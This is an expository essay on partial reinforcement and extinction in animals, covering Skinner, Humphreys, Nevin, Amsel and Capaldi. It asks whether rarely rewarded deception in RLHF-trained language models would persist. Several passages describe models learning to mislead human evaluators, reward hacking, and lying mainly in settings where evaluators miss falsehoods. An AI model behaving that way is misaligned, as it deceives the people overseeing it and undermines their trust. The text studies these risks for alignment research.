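# Partial reinforcement and whether intermittently rewarded deception persists

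## Occasional reward, extinction and the question about deception

Partial reinforcement means rewarding a behaviour only some of the times it occurs. Psychologists have studied it since the first half of the twentieth century, mostly in animals. It is best known for the counterintuitive finding that, once all reward stops, a behaviour that was rewarded only occasionally often lasts longer than one that was rewarded every time.

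The same pattern can arise when engineers train an artificial neural network with rewards and the evaluator who gives them makes mistakes. An evaluator who falls for a false answer one time in ten is unintentionally rewarding false answers on a partial schedule. If the animal findings apply to neural networks at all, they give some reason to doubt that the false answers would disappear quickly once the evaluator improved and stopped falling for them, even though they had rarely been rewarded.

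### The vocabulary of conditioning

An everyday example is a dog that gets a scrap when it begs at the dinner table and begs more on later evenings. The scrap is the reward, the strengthening of the begging is reinforcement, and the period in which begging is rewarded and increases is acquisition. A schedule is the rule that decides which instances of begging are rewarded. A continuous schedule rewards every instance, while a partial schedule, which psychologists also call intermittent, rewards only some. If the family then stops giving scraps, extinction means both the phase without scraps and the decline of the begging during it. Resistance to extinction is how long, or how strongly, the begging continues. A dog still begging after a month has shown more resistance than one that stopped within three evenings.

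The partial reinforcement extinction effect (PREE) is greater resistance to extinction after partial reinforcement than after continuous reinforcement. Experimenters have reported it in several species, with exceptions.

It also matters whether the dog can predict when it will get scraps. A dog that gets scraps one time in ten might get them at random, or from a grandmother who visits every tenth evening and always gives in, while the parents never do. The dog eats the same amount over a month either way, but it can predict the grandmother's scraps perfectly from her presence. This is called cued intermittency, as opposed to random intermittency. Once the dog has learned the cue, it is in effect on a continuous schedule when the grandmother visits and on no schedule when she doesn't. Evaluators of AI systems are also unlikely to err purely at random. They are likely to miss more on long documents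 and unfamiliar subjects, and a learner may be able to recognise both.

### How reward changes a language model

A language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece. Its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, give every possible continuation of a text some probability, and the model picks each piece at random according to those probabilities. Reinforcement learning researchers call this rule for assigning probabilities a policy. In these terms, a disposition to lie is a raised probability of false and persuasive output in certain situations.

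Developers usually train the network to predict large amounts of existing text before starting reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the network receives a prompt and produces one or more outputs. Each output then gets a numerical reward from a person, a program such as a set of software tests, or a reward model, which is a second network trained to imitate human judgements. An algorithm slightly adjusts the first network's weights to make highly rewarded outputs more likely and poorly rewarded ones less likely, and the process repeats with another prompt.

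The usual algorithms for that last step are policy-gradient methods. They subtract a baseline, roughly the model's expected score on that prompt, from each output's reward to get its advantage. Suppose a model writes ten answers to one question and an evaluator approves three, with approval worth 1 and rejection 0. If the baseline is the average score, 0.3, each approved answer has an advantage of 0.7 and each rejected answer has an advantage of −0.3. The algorithm pushes the probability of approved answers up and that of rejected answers down, in proportion to the size of their advantages. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method, calculates its baseline from a group of answers in much this way. An answer's truth affects the calculation only through its score, so if one of the three approved answers was a convincing falsehood, it gets the same push as the two correct ones.

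This procedure differs from the case of the dog at the table in ways that affect extinction. A dog keeps learning at every dinner, whereas a network learns only while the training loop runs. Once developers freeze the weights and release the model, a user who sees through a lie and closes the window does not make the lie any less probable. Withholding reward also works only by comparison within the group. If all ten answers score 0, the average is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the scores don't change the model. A lie that is no longer rewarded therefore becomes less likely only when another answer in the group scores higher. An output that the model never produces during training gets no score, so its probability can change only through changes in neighbouring behaviour.

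### Evidence that training can mislead evaluators

In this kind of training, deception means output that earns reward by leading an evaluator or user to a false belief, whether or not the model intends it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used paid human evaluators to test whether ordinary training makes a model more misleading. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a widely used method in which a reward model stands in for people.

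In one task the model answered a two-choice question about a passage of several thousand words and argued for its answer, and in the other it wrote a program. For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one trained on the general preferences of chatbot users. For the programs, they rewarded any solution that passed the two simplest tests available, because a pilot study had shown that human checkers mostly rely on a few simple tests. Forty-five people then judged outputs from before and after the training, without being told which version of the model had produced them. They had three minutes for a question and ten for a program.

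Approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points across the three set-ups, while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted as right (the false-positive rate) rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent with the task-specific reward model, from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent with the general one, and from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent for programs. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs the model wrote after training, and wrote slightly more tests for them, so lack of effort does not explain the increase. The model had invented evidence before training too, but afterwards people found the inventions more convincing, and some faulty programs passed every test that an evaluator wrote.

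A false-positive rate can also be treated as a reinforcement schedule. If people accept 41 per cent of wrong answers, a learner that got its rewards directly from them would be rewarded for about four in ten wrong answers. In the experiment itself, automatic scorers gave the rewards. Researchers normally fix the reward rate before an animal experiment begins. Here the rate changed because training favours the falsehoods that are accepted, so a lie that is rarely rewarded at first may be rewarded more often later.

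Later work has weakened the case that ordinary training has this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and argued that major bugs may account for much of the result. In the question task, the reward model never received the passage, so it could reward only arguments that sounded right. The model being trained received a passage so short that, by another language model's estimate, it lacked the necessary information in 86 to 88 per cent of cases. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll gave both models the full text, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, true accuracy rose above 70 per cent. They also no longer saw reward hacking, which is earning the measured reward without doing the intended task.

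When they kept the new model and prompts in their re-run but cut the passages short again, accuracy stayed near chance but the reward hacking did not return, so the missing text cannot be the whole explanation. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and left out the human study. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The original team replied that they had deliberately restricted what the reward model could see, to represent judges with no time to check a long document, and that cutting long inputs is common practice.

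The experiment now supports a narrower claim than its title makes. Training can make wrong answers more persuasive to people, at least in some models, when the scorer cannot check the answers and the model cannot determine the correct ones. The experiment does not estimate how often developers create these conditions by accident.

### Why rare payoffs seem harmless

One could argue that a lie which works one time in ten deserves little worry. Each success makes the lie somewhat more likely and each failure somewhat less, so with nine failures for every success, any tendency to lie that survives training should be weak. A better evaluator and a short further round of training might be enough to remove it. On this view, the dangerous lies are the ones that nearly always work, and an evaluator who catches most lies has dealt with most of the problem.

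The argument is that a low payoff produces a weak disposition, and that a weak disposition disappears quickly. The partial reinforcement extinction effect (PREE), where it holds, casts doubt on the second step, because a behaviour can be modest in strength when the rewards end and still decline slowly.

Rarely rewarded deception can still become a strong disposition, because training reinforces an output according to how its reward compares with that of the alternatives. If a model cannot answer a question and the evaluator gives nothing for admitting ignorance, a confident invention that succeeds one time in ten is the best output available. Its average advantage is positive, and continued training can make it the usual response. The shortened passages in the experiment by Wen and colleagues may have created a situation of this kind. If an honest answer earns approval half the time, training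 favors it over the invention, and there is little deception left to extinguish.

### An exchange about what reward strengthens

The question of whether rewarded deception lasts came up in the comments on "The shard theory of human values", a 2022 post by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems pursue what people want. A notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), describes human values as influences on decisions, called shards, that are formed by reinforcement events and become active in particular contexts. For example, when a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward centre responds. Credit assignment, the process that determines what a reward strengthens, then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke.

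One commenter objected that this picture resembles RLHF and seems to share its flaws. If an act fools people into signalling that it was kind or helpful, the reward will strengthen whatever led to the act. The commenter mentioned a robot gripper that moved in front of the camera and so appeared to have picked up an object. The commenter suggested that the problem is limited among humans because people cannot reliably deceive each other.

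A defender of the theory replied by asking what the reward strengthens. Suppose an AI system falsely claims to have saved someone's life, and people believe the claim and reward it. From the outside, this looks like a reward for deception, but the update acts on the computations that produced the sentence, which may have nothing to do with deceiving anyone. If the system made the claim because it predicted approval, the reward strengthens approval-seeking, which the defender considered a different problem. If the claim came from a habit of sometimes writing whatever continuation the earlier text training suggests, the reward strengthens that habit.

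The commenter conceded the point about the label but maintained that whatever grows will presumably produce more false claims of rescue. The defender replied tentatively that if the system just repeats the claim, "we will find out and stop rewarding that". The exception would be a system that had planned to get reward by making a false claim, but such a system would already have been deceptive.

The point about computations is sound. Two networks can produce the same false sentence for different reasons, and the same reward will then change them differently. The closing answer is much less secure. It depends on people noticing the falsehood and on the false claims stopping once the reward stops. The second condition assumes that extinction works, and the reply gives no argument for that.

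The assumption could fail for several reasons. Discovery is often incomplete. An evaluator who used to miss half of the false claims and now misses a tenth of them still rewards some, only less often. Extinction also requires training to continue after the discovery and the model to keep making the claim during that training, since otherwise no claims go unrewarded. The defender's own point about computations raises another difficulty, because if the original reward strengthened a general tendency to seek approval, rewards for true and agreeable statements will sustain that tendency long after the story about the rescue stops earning reward.

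Animal experiments are an obvious place to look for evidence on what happens when reward stops, and shard theory encourages the comparison. Pope told Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, that humans basically learn mainly by minimising prediction errors, together with reward signals, much as large networks do in training. But he also said that such training, including the brain's own learning, is very difficult to reason about by analogy. That warning applies to the PREE too, so researchers can use results from rats to decide what to test in a network, but they still have to run the test.

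### Four questions about a behaviour that has lost its reward

To ask simply whether a lie "persists" invites confusion, because the word covers several quantities that can vary separately:

- How strong is the behaviour at the moment when reward stops?
- How fast does it decline after that?
- How easily does it return if the reward comes back?
- In which situations does it appear?

A stronger habit of deception can fade faster than a weaker one. In an invented example, one model lies in 60 per cent of its outputs when the evaluator improves, and the rate halves with every 100 steps of further training. Another starts at 20 per cent and halves every 400 steps. After 400 steps, the first model lies in just under 4 per cent of its outputs and the second in 10 per cent. Measuring only at the start would therefore rank the two models in the opposite order from measuring only at the end.

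Reacquisition is the return of an extinguished behaviour when it is rewarded again. It matters because developers often retrain a model with different evaluators and data. If a lie has fallen to one output in a thousand, it will still appear occasionally in a long training run, and a careless evaluator who rewards it can make it more frequent again. If the lie's probability is practically zero, the evaluator has no lie to reward.

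An average can hide behaviour that depends on the situation. A dog that has learned that the grandmother feeds it from the table may beg on only one evening in ten, which looks like a mild habit, but it begs every time she sits down to eat. If the parents become stricter, it still begs on her evenings. Similarly, a model that has learned to recognise which evaluators, documents or subjects let a falsehood through could lie rarely overall but almost always in those cases, and better checking elsewhere would not reduce its lying there.

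## Rats, pigeons and eyeblinks: the effect and its exceptions

Most animal experiments on partial reinforcement test how fast a behaviour declines after its last reward. The results are usually clear within one design but conflict across designs. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what experimenters held equal between groups and how they measured the decline.

### Three founding experiments

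B. F. Skinner, the American psychologist who did most to establish the study of schedules, at first rewarded his rats for either every bar press or none. According to the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Schedules of Reinforcement* (2015), one Saturday afternoon he ran low on food pellets, which he made himself, and asked why every press had to earn one. He switched to partial reinforcement, with a one-minute interval between pellets. In *The Behavior of Organisms* (1938) he described rats that had to wait three to twelve minutes between pellets. They kept pressing steadily, about twenty times per pellet, and after the pellets stopped they pressed for longer than rats that had earned one with every press.

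Lloyd Humphreys (1939) compared groups of people in an experiment on blinking. A light came on, a puff of air struck the eye, and after some repetitions people blinked at the light itself. This is classical conditioning, in which the second event follows the signal whatever the subject does. In operant or instrumental conditioning, which Skinner studied, the subject has to act to earn the reward. The puff is not a reward, but psychologists call it a reinforcer because it strengthens the response to the light.

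Humphreys gave one group 96 trials with a puff of air on each, another 96 trials with a puff on a random half, and a third 48 trials with a puff on each. By the end of training, those who got the puff half the time blinked at the light about as often as those who had 96 puffs. When the puffs stopped, they went on blinking for longer than either of the other groups.

Humphreys needed the group with 48 trials because a half-time schedule cannot match a continuous one in both trials and puffs. Over 96 trials, the half-time schedule delivers 48 puffs and the continuous schedule delivers 96. If he had compared only those two groups, the difference in extinction might have come from the number of puffs, since more continuously rewarded trials often lead to faster extinction, according to the textbook chapter *Resistance to Extinction*. The continuous group with 48 trials received as many puffs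 as the half-time group but saw the light half as often. The half-time group outlasted both continuous groups, so neither the number of puffs nor the number of times the light appeared can explain the result alone.

Jenkins, McFann and Clayton (1950) rewarded pigeons with grain either for every peck or at irregular intervals, and matched the groups on the number of rewards. In extinction, the birds from the irregular schedule pecked far more. But they also entered extinction with much more practice, because pigeons can peck as often as they like and those on an irregular schedule make many unrewarded pecks between rewards.

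Whether a PREE appears can depend on whether the groups are matched on trials or on reinforcements. *Partial Reinforcement of a Conditioned Emotional Response* (Hilton, 1967) describes two experiments by Fitzgerald on dogs whose hearts came to beat faster at a signal for shock. In the first, every dog had twelve trials, so the group shocked on half its trials received only six shocks, and Fitzgerald found no PREE. In the second, the partial group had twelve trials with shock and twelve without, which matched the continuous group on shocks, and its response stayed higher throughout extinction. However, those dogs had also struggled more late in training, and struggling raises heart rate. A similar choice arises in training networks. If two models train for the same number of steps, but one evaluator rewards every lie and the other rewards one in ten, the models may be matched on attempts but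 not on rewards.

Hilton also set out criteria for calling a difference in extinction a PREE. The evidence is most convincing when the partially reinforced group responds less than the continuously reinforced group at the end of training but more during extinction, so that the curves cross. It is nearly as convincing when the groups finish training at the same level and then separate. If the partial group is already ahead in training and stays ahead, the schedule may have had no separate effect on extinction. If the partial group starts extinction lower and both groups reach zero together, the continuous group's responding has fallen faster, but perhaps only because it started higher.

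In another of Fitzgerald's experiments, from 1963, dogs that got acid in the mouth on every trial salivated more at the signal by the end of training than dogs that got it on half or a quarter of the trials. They then lost a larger percentage of that response in extinction, which Fitzgerald counted as a PREE. But the partially reinforced dogs never salivated more than they did during extinction.

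### How partial schedules affect learning

Gibbon, Farrell and colleagues (1980), in *Partial reinforcement in autoshaping with pigeons*, found that whether occasional reward slows learning depends on whether one counts trials or rewards. In autoshaping, a small disc lights up for a few seconds and grain sometimes follows, whether or not the pigeon pecks. Pigeons start pecking at the light anyway. Gibbon and colleagues used five probabilities of grain, from one in ten to certainty, and five average gaps between trials, from 15 to 250 seconds, with a separate group of birds for each of the 25 combinations. They counted a bird as having learned once it pecked on at least three of four consecutive trials.

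The birds needed more trials to learn when grain was rarer, but the number of times they got grain before learning hardly varied with its probability. In an earlier experiment that the paper discusses, pigeons given grain on every trial took a median of 172 trials to make their first peck. Pigeons given grain on a quarter of trials took 263, but received grain only about 66 times in those trials. Gibbon and colleagues also reviewed 24 experiments in several species. Fourteen showed reliably slower learning per trial under partial reinforcement, while only two showed unambiguously slower learning per reward.

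If it takes a roughly constant number of rewards to establish a behaviour, one that is rewarded one time in ten needs about ten times as many attempts as one that is rewarded every time. If the same held for networks, deception that was rarely rewarded would take longer to establish, but a long training run might include enough attempts to establish it anyway.

How strong a behaviour becomes by the end of training does not depend in any simple way on how often it is rewarded. The pigeons on partial schedules eventually pecked faster than those on the continuous one, although they pecked at least once on about the same share of trials. Gibbon and colleagues suspected that birds certain of food turned towards the food hopper near the end of each trial, which left less time for pecking. Humphreys's half-time group blinked about as often as the continuous group, while Fitzgerald's dogs salivated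 less on partial schedules. Pavlov successfully trained one dog by giving food after every second presentation of a signal, and then after every third presentation of another. When he gave food after only every fourth presentation of a new signal, the response did not develop even after many trials. The argument that rare payoffs are harmless starts from the claim that a low payoff produces a weak habit, which has only mixed support in animals.

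### Counting trials or counting missed rewards

Gibbon and colleagues applied the same distinction to extinction. They gave each bird ten sessions without grain, each with as many trials as a training session. Birds from the continuous schedule had 25 trials per session and birds from the one-in-ten schedule had about 250, so in each session every bird missed 25 rewards that it could have expected from its training.

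Gibbon and colleagues found a clear PREE over the first 250 trials. Birds that had received grain less often in training kept up more of their earlier pecking rate, though with long gaps between trials this held mainly for the one-in-ten groups. But by trial 250 the continuous birds had missed 250 expected rewards and the one-in-ten birds only 25. When the researchers compared the birds after equal numbers of missed rewards, the PREE disappeared, and pecking declined at about the same rate whatever the training schedule had been.

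Shull and Grimes (2006), in *Resistance to Extinction following Variable-Interval Reinforcement*, found that the relation between reward rate and persistence could reverse depending on how persistence was measured. Their rats poked a lighted key with their noses on variable-interval schedules, which give food for the first response after an unpredictable time. The average interval ranged from 16 minutes (about four rewards an hour) to 15 seconds (about 240 an hour). Each schedule ran for 20 daily sessions, followed by one session of extinction. Responding declined more slowly after the leaner schedules when measured the ordinary way, much as in the PREE, but more slowly after the richer ones when measured per expected reward omitted.

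Both statements can be true of the same rats. Let *I* be the average time per reward in training and *H* the time that extinction takes to halve the behaviour, and suppose that

*H* = *k* × *I*^*a*

where *k* and *a* are constants. The number of expected rewards that the animal misses while its behaviour halves is then

*H* / *I* = *k* × *I*^(*a* − 1).

If *a* lies between 0 and 1, a longer interval increases *H* but reduces *H*/*I*. With the invented values *k* = 10 and *a* = 0.5, a rat trained at 16-minute intervals takes 40 minutes to halve its responding and misses 2.5 rewards in that time. A rat trained at quarter-minute intervals takes 5 minutes and misses 20 rewards. The pigeons of Gibbon and colleagues declined about equally per missed reward across schedules, which puts *a* closer to 1 when *I* and *H* are counted in trials. An exponent of 0 would mean no PREE on the ordinary measure,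 *H*. A negative exponent would mean that behaviour lasts longer after rich reward, whether measured by *H* or *H*/*I*.

For someone who wants to remove a behaviour, the useful measure is how many trials or how much time removal takes. A developer has to run every further training step, whether or not the old evaluator would have rewarded a lie on that step. Even if the PREE disappeared when extinction was measured in missed rewards, the lie would still take more training to remove. Counting missed rewards matters more for explaining the effect, because an animal that rarely got food may need longer to find out that the food has stopped, without having formed a stronger habit.

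The effect of a reward's size varies between experiments too. Shull and Grimes also trained rats on a single variable-interval schedule, giving four pellets per reward in some blocks of sessions and one in others, and the rats resisted extinction more after the larger reward. The textbook chapter describes the opposite under continuous reinforcement, where larger rewards lead to faster extinction. Costa, da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting effects of reinforcer rate and magnitude on differential resistance to change*, disrupted people's responding in a computer task by increasing the force required to respond. In two experiments, the size of the reward made no difference.

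### One animal under two schedules

In the original experiments, each subject was trained on only one schedule. When experimenters train the same animal on both schedules, with a different signal for each, the PREE often shrinks or reverses. Pavlik and Carlton reported a reversal in rats in 1965 in *A Reversed Partial-Reinforcement Effect*. The effect may shrink partly because an animal that misses some rewards under one signal can carry what it learns over to the other.

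When the two signals alternate within a session, psychologists call the arrangement a multiple schedule. John Nevin used it with pigeons in the 1970s. Pecking the disc produced food often when it was one colour and seldom when it was another. Once the birds pecked steadily under both colours, Nevin disrupted the pecking, either by giving free food between the coloured periods or by stopping the food altogether. The birds kept up a larger proportion of their earlier pecking rate under the colour that had signalled frequent food. Other researchers have since found the same pattern in rats, goldfish and people.

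Nevin explained it by analogy with physics. A moving body has a velocity and a mass, and the mass determines how much a given force will slow it. He proposed that behaviour likewise has a rate and a separate resistance to change, and that frequent reward in a situation increases the resistance. He called the combination behavioural momentum. If he is right, the PREE is puzzling, because continuous reinforcement is the richest schedule and should produce the most persistent behaviour.

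In *Behavioral Momentum and the Partial Reinforcement Effect* (1988), Nevin argued that the ordinary comparison mixes two influences. Rich reward makes behaviour more resistant to change, but the end of continuous reward is so drastic and conspicuous that responding drops at once. The end of occasional reward at first looks much like another unrewarded stretch, and this difference can outweigh the greater resistance. He also objected to using total responses in extinction as the measure, because an animal that starts at a high rate can produce a large total even while its behaviour declines quickly. He argued that free responding, such as pecking or bar pressing, was often more persistent after continuous reinforcement when judged by how steeply it fell.

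Rat experiments by Shull and his colleagues support the idea that it matters whether each animal gets both schedules or only one. In Shull, Gaynor and Grimes (2002), *Response rate viewed as engagement bouts*, rats poked a lighted key for food, and each rat had both a rich and a lean schedule. The key alternated every 50 seconds between blinking and steady light. One signalled 60 pellets an hour and the other 15. In extinction, responding was more persistent under the rich signal. When Shull and Grimes later gave rats one schedule at a time, responding in extinction was more persistent after lean reward. The result reversed even though the species, the response and the kind of food were the same. The two experiments also used different reward rates, so the arrangement of the schedules may not account for the whole reversal.

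In one condition of the 2002 experiment, the rats earned only a quarter of the pellets under the rich signal, and the rest arrived whatever the rats did. The rats therefore earned about 15 pellets an hour under either signal, but responding lasted longer under the rich one. This fits Nevin's view that resistance depends on all the reward a situation provides, including reward the behaviour did not produce.

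The comparison with policy-gradient training is also weakest for free reward. If an evaluator adds the same bonus to every answer in a group, the average rises by the same amount and no answer's advantage changes. The bonus would therefore not strengthen a lie the way free pellets seem to strengthen a rat's responding. A network might still show the other half of the pattern, with lies lasting longest in the situations where they used to work most often.

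### Fear, and a failure to find the effect

The evidence is least consistent in classical conditioning of animals. Hilton wrote in 1967 that researchers easily obtained the partial reinforcement extinction effect when animals worked for rewards, but had extreme difficulty producing a substantial or reliable effect with classical procedures. His rats pressed a bar for food and learned to stop pressing when a signal warned of a shock. Their fear of the signal took longer to extinguish when the shock had followed it only some of the time in training.

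Hilton also changed the size of the effect by changing the order of training. A long run of signals without shock early in the partial schedule made the PREE larger, while extra training before the partial schedule, with a shock after every signal, eliminated it. Fitzgerald and two colleagues had given dogs continuous reinforcement after the partial schedule instead, and most of the extra persistence survived, although the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Order could also matter for deception. A lie might succeed rarely at first and then more often as training makes it more convincing, or it might succeed reliably at first and then less often as the evaluator improves. The two animal results suggest that extra persistence is more likely in the first case, but the experiments used different species and responses, and neither tested a behaviour that the animal performed to earn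 a reward.

*No effect of partial reinforcement on fear extinction learning and memory* (Cazares, 2025) reports a series of attempts to find the PREE in mice. The mice learned that a tone could precede a foot shock, and how much they froze at the tone was the measure of fear. In the first experiment, one group heard three tones a day, each followed by a shock, and another heard six, three of them followed by a shock. After two days, all the mice heard twelve tones a day without shocks for three days, in a chamber that looked and smelled different. Freezing declined at about the same pace in both groups.

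Cazares then varied the experiment in several ways, and the PREE never appeared during extinction:

- twice as many shocks in training;
- a weaker shock, with an extra group for which only three tones in 30 brought a shock;
- one day of training instead of two;
- a session of 20 tones without shock between the training days, modelled on Hilton's work.

The added session reduced freezing, contrary to the prediction. This failure is hard to explain by how the groups were matched or how extinction was counted, though both changed the result in other experiments. Cazares matched the groups on shocks, as Fitzgerald had when he found an effect, and compared extinction tone by tone, the kind of count that had produced a PREE in Gibbon and colleagues' pigeons.

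Cazares's failure to detect a difference between groups does not show that there is none, especially in the weak-shock experiment, which had about eight mice per schedule. The title's claim about memory is too broad. In the weak-shock experiment, mice shocked after half the tones froze more than the other groups when tested again 2 and 30 days after extinction. The groups in the experiment with doubled training also differed at those tests, but the article's text and a figure caption contradict each other about which group was more fearful.

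According to Cazares, earlier studies of fear in rodents had given mixed results, although studies of human fear conditioning had consistently found a PREE. The mice may not have shown one because they received several tones in each session, while some experiments with clearer effects used one trial per session over many more days. Another possible reason is that freezing is a fixed defence against predators and depends less on the schedule than searching for food does.

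Extinction did not erase the fear under either schedule. In the first experiment, all groups froze more 30 days after extinction than they had after 2 days, which psychologists call spontaneous recovery. According to the textbook chapter, animals also typically relearn an extinguished response faster than they first learned it. Only this faster relearning has a counterpart in a network, because time alone does not change a network's weights.

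### Where the effect is dependable

The PREE is most reliable when separate groups of animals each learn under one schedule, work for a reward, and have their persistence measured in responses, trials or time. Under these conditions, it occurs in more than one species and with different spacings between trials. For example, Papini, Penagos-Corzo and Pérez-Acosta (2019) note in *Avian Emotions* that it occurs in birds whether trials are close together or far apart. Under other conditions, the effect may be absent or reversed, especially when the same animal has experienced both a situation with frequent rewards and one with infrequent rewards.

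Training a language model can resemble either arrangement. One developer might train a model with an evaluator who believes every lie, while another trains a separate model with an evaluator who believes one lie in ten. This is like comparing separate groups of pigeons, and the PREE would predict that the second model's lies take longer to remove. If a single model meets both evaluators and can tell them apart, the arrangement is closer to a multiple schedule, and Nevin's results would suggest that its lies persist longer with the evaluator who used to believe them all.

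## Rats in a runway: why missing rewards might teach persistence

When food stops appearing at the end of an alley, a rat that found it on half its runs usually keeps running longer than a rat that found it every time. This partial reinforcement extinction effect (PREE) is hard to reconcile with the idea that reward simply strengthens a habit. In the American psychologist Clark Hull's influential 1943 theory, habits grow only on rewarded trials, and stronger habits take longer to extinguish. If both rats had made the same number of runs, the one rewarded half the time should therefore have the weaker habit and give up first.

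In *The sequential view*, Capaldi (1994) reviewed more than three decades of his own work on this puzzle. He argued that theorists had to stop assuming that reinforcement schedules differ only in how much they teach. In his view, a rat that sometimes finds no reward learns something that a rat on continuous reinforcement never learns, though psychologists disagree about what that is.

### The procedure

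A runway is a straight alley with a start box at one end and a goal box at the other. The experimenter puts a hungry rat in the start box, opens the door and times the run. The goal box contains food only on rewarded trials. In extinction it is always empty, and the rat gradually slows down or stops running. Unlike a pigeon pecking freely at a disc, the rat makes only one run per trial, so the experimenter controls how much practice it gets, the order of rewarded and unrewarded runs, and the time between them.

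*Individual differences in proactive interference in rats (Rattus Norvegicus)* describes a typical schedule. For three days the rats explored the alley, with food pellets scattered over the goal box. For the next ten days they made two runs a day, five or six minutes apart. Each rat spent ten seconds in the start box before a run and ten seconds in the goal box after reaching the food. Both runs brought food on the first day, only the first run did on the second day, and neither did on the third. The order stayed irregular after that, and about half of the twenty runs brought food.

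### Extinction that is hard to notice

The simplest explanation is the discrimination account, which O. H. Mowrer and a colleague named Jones proposed. It holds that an animal keeps responding until it can tell that the situation has changed. For a rat that has always found food, the first empty goal box is new. For a rat that has found food on a random half of its runs, one empty box is normal, but ten in a row would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times. If food came on one run in ten, ten empty boxes would happen about a third of the time. The account requires only that extinction resembles training more closely after partial reinforcement, not that the rat calculates these odds. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* mentions a simulated learner that showed the PREE because it told situations apart by the time since its last reward.

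An experiment by Tyler, Wortz and Bitterman (1953), which Capaldi describes, fits this account well. They rewarded some rats on every second run and others on half of their runs in an irregular order. The rats on the alternating schedule learned the pattern, running faster when food was due. They also extinguished sooner than the rats on the irregular schedule. Both groups had found food equally often, but two empty boxes in a row were new to the rats used to strict alternation.

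However, the discrimination account implies that a period of continuous reinforcement just before extinction should remove most of the PREE, because the change to no reward would then be obvious. Fitzgerald's dogs seem to have kept most of their extra persistence after such a period.

In a University of Sydney doctoral thesis, *Mechanisms of the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect*, Chan tested a related implication with rats. If partial reinforcement is hard to tell apart from no reward, the confusion should work in both directions. Rats that have already met a signal without food should be slower to notice when it starts to bring food occasionally than when it starts to do so every time. Chan found that earlier unrewarded exposure had no effect on how fast rats learned under either schedule. Whatever produces the PREE therefore seems to work in only one direction.

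Another difficulty is that the account doesn't specify what the animal compares. It could be a feeling, a memory of the last few runs or an estimate of how often food comes. Later theories were each based on one of these, so experimenters could test their predictions separately.

### Running while expecting disappointment

Abram Amsel's 1958 theory is based on frustration. *Frustrative nonreward* (Green, Leibenluft and colleagues, 2026) defines frustration as the negative emotion that follows when an expected reward is unexpectedly missing, reduced, delayed or out of reach. An animal that expects no reward is therefore not frustrated when none comes. Green and colleagues describe an early demonstration from 1928 in which monkeys expecting a banana found a piece of lettuce instead. Monkeys normally accept lettuce, but these rejected it and even behaved aggressively towards the experimenter.

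In Amsel's theory, persistence develops in stages. A rat first has to find food often enough to expect it. An empty goal box then frustrates the rat, and after several empty boxes it begins to feel some of that frustration in the alley. It now expects both food and disappointment, so it is inclined both to run and to hold back. On some trials it runs anyway and finds food, and the frustration it feels in the alley becomes a cue to run. When extinction begins, every empty box adds to this frustration, which the rat has already learned to respond to by running.

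A rat on continuous reinforcement has had no such training. It first becomes frustrated in extinction, when food no longer follows running, so frustration can't become a cue for running. Frustration is also unpleasant, so anything the rat does to escape the alley brings relief and competes with running.

Some animals and people may not learn to tolerate frustration in this way. According to *How to Improve Behavioral Parent and Teacher Training for Children with ADHD*, Amsel thought that children with ADHD do not persist under intermittent reward because they do not develop this tolerance.

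Amsel and Roussel tested the claim that missing an expected food reward is arousing by joining two alleys end to end. Rats always found food at the end of the second alley but only half the time at the end of the first. They ran faster down the second alley after finding no food in the first. *Resistance to Extinction* also describes an experiment in which Daly stopped feeding rats where they had come to expect food, then let them learn a response that got them out. They learned it even though escape was the only reward. Both experiments suggest that missing an expected reward affects a rat's motivation, but neither shows that frustration keeps rats running in extinction.

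Better evidence for the theory comes from the size of the reward. Rats used to large rewards usually extinguish faster than rats used to small ones after continuous reinforcement, but more slowly after partial reinforcement. Amsel could explain both results. Losing a large reward is more frustrating, which speeds extinction in rats that have never had to run while frustrated. Under partial reinforcement, this frustration has repeatedly come before a large reward, so it becomes a strong cue to run. Capaldi could explain the second result without frustration, but he accepted that Amsel's theory explained some things his own could not, such as why partially reinforced rats run faster than continuously reinforced rats in the first part of the alley and slower near the goal.

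The theory is harder to reconcile with results from very short training. Rats can be frustrated only if they expect food, and that expectation should take several rewarded runs to develop. Hug estimated that rats needed about eight rewarded runs before a missing reward visibly changed how they ran. But Godbout, Ziff and Capaldi found a PREE in rats that had received food only two to five times.

Capaldi and Waters then ran an experiment in which the early empty boxes could not have been frustrating. One group of rats made five rewarded runs and another made ten. A third group made five unrewarded runs followed by five rewarded ones. The third group had never found food in the alley when they met the empty boxes, so they had no reason to expect any. On Amsel's theory, once the rewards ended, they should have stopped running as soon as the rats given only five rewarded runs, but they kept running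 longer. This result also counts against a simple discrimination account, since both groups went into extinction straight after five consecutive rewards.

Experiments with so few runs show that a PREE can develop without frustration. They don't rule out frustration as a further cause after weeks of training, when rats have had time to learn to expect food.

### An unrewarded run as a cue for the next

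Capaldi's sequential theory uses a memory in place of the feeling. It assumes that a rat in the start box remembers what it found last time. This memory is part of the situation in which the rat runs, like the look and smell of the alley, so reward can make it a cue for running too.

Suppose a rat runs to an empty goal box and finds food on its next run. It began the second run remembering the empty box, so the food strengthens its tendency to run when it has that memory. If this happens often enough, the memory becomes a cue to run. In extinction, when food no longer comes, every run after the first empty box begins with that cue.

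A rat that finds food on one run and an empty box on the next starts the unrewarded run remembering food. The empty box can weaken that memory as a cue for running, but it doesn't teach the rat to connect the memory of an empty box with food. The weakened cue matters little in extinction, because the rat soon has no recent food to remember. Capaldi therefore expected persistence to depend on how often an unrewarded run comes just before a rewarded one.

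Suppose a rat makes three runs a day. If it finds nothing, then food, then food, it gets one pairing each day between the memory of an empty box and food. If it finds food, then food, then nothing, it eats just as often but gets no such pairing within the day. It can get one only if it still remembers the empty box when it finds food the next morning.

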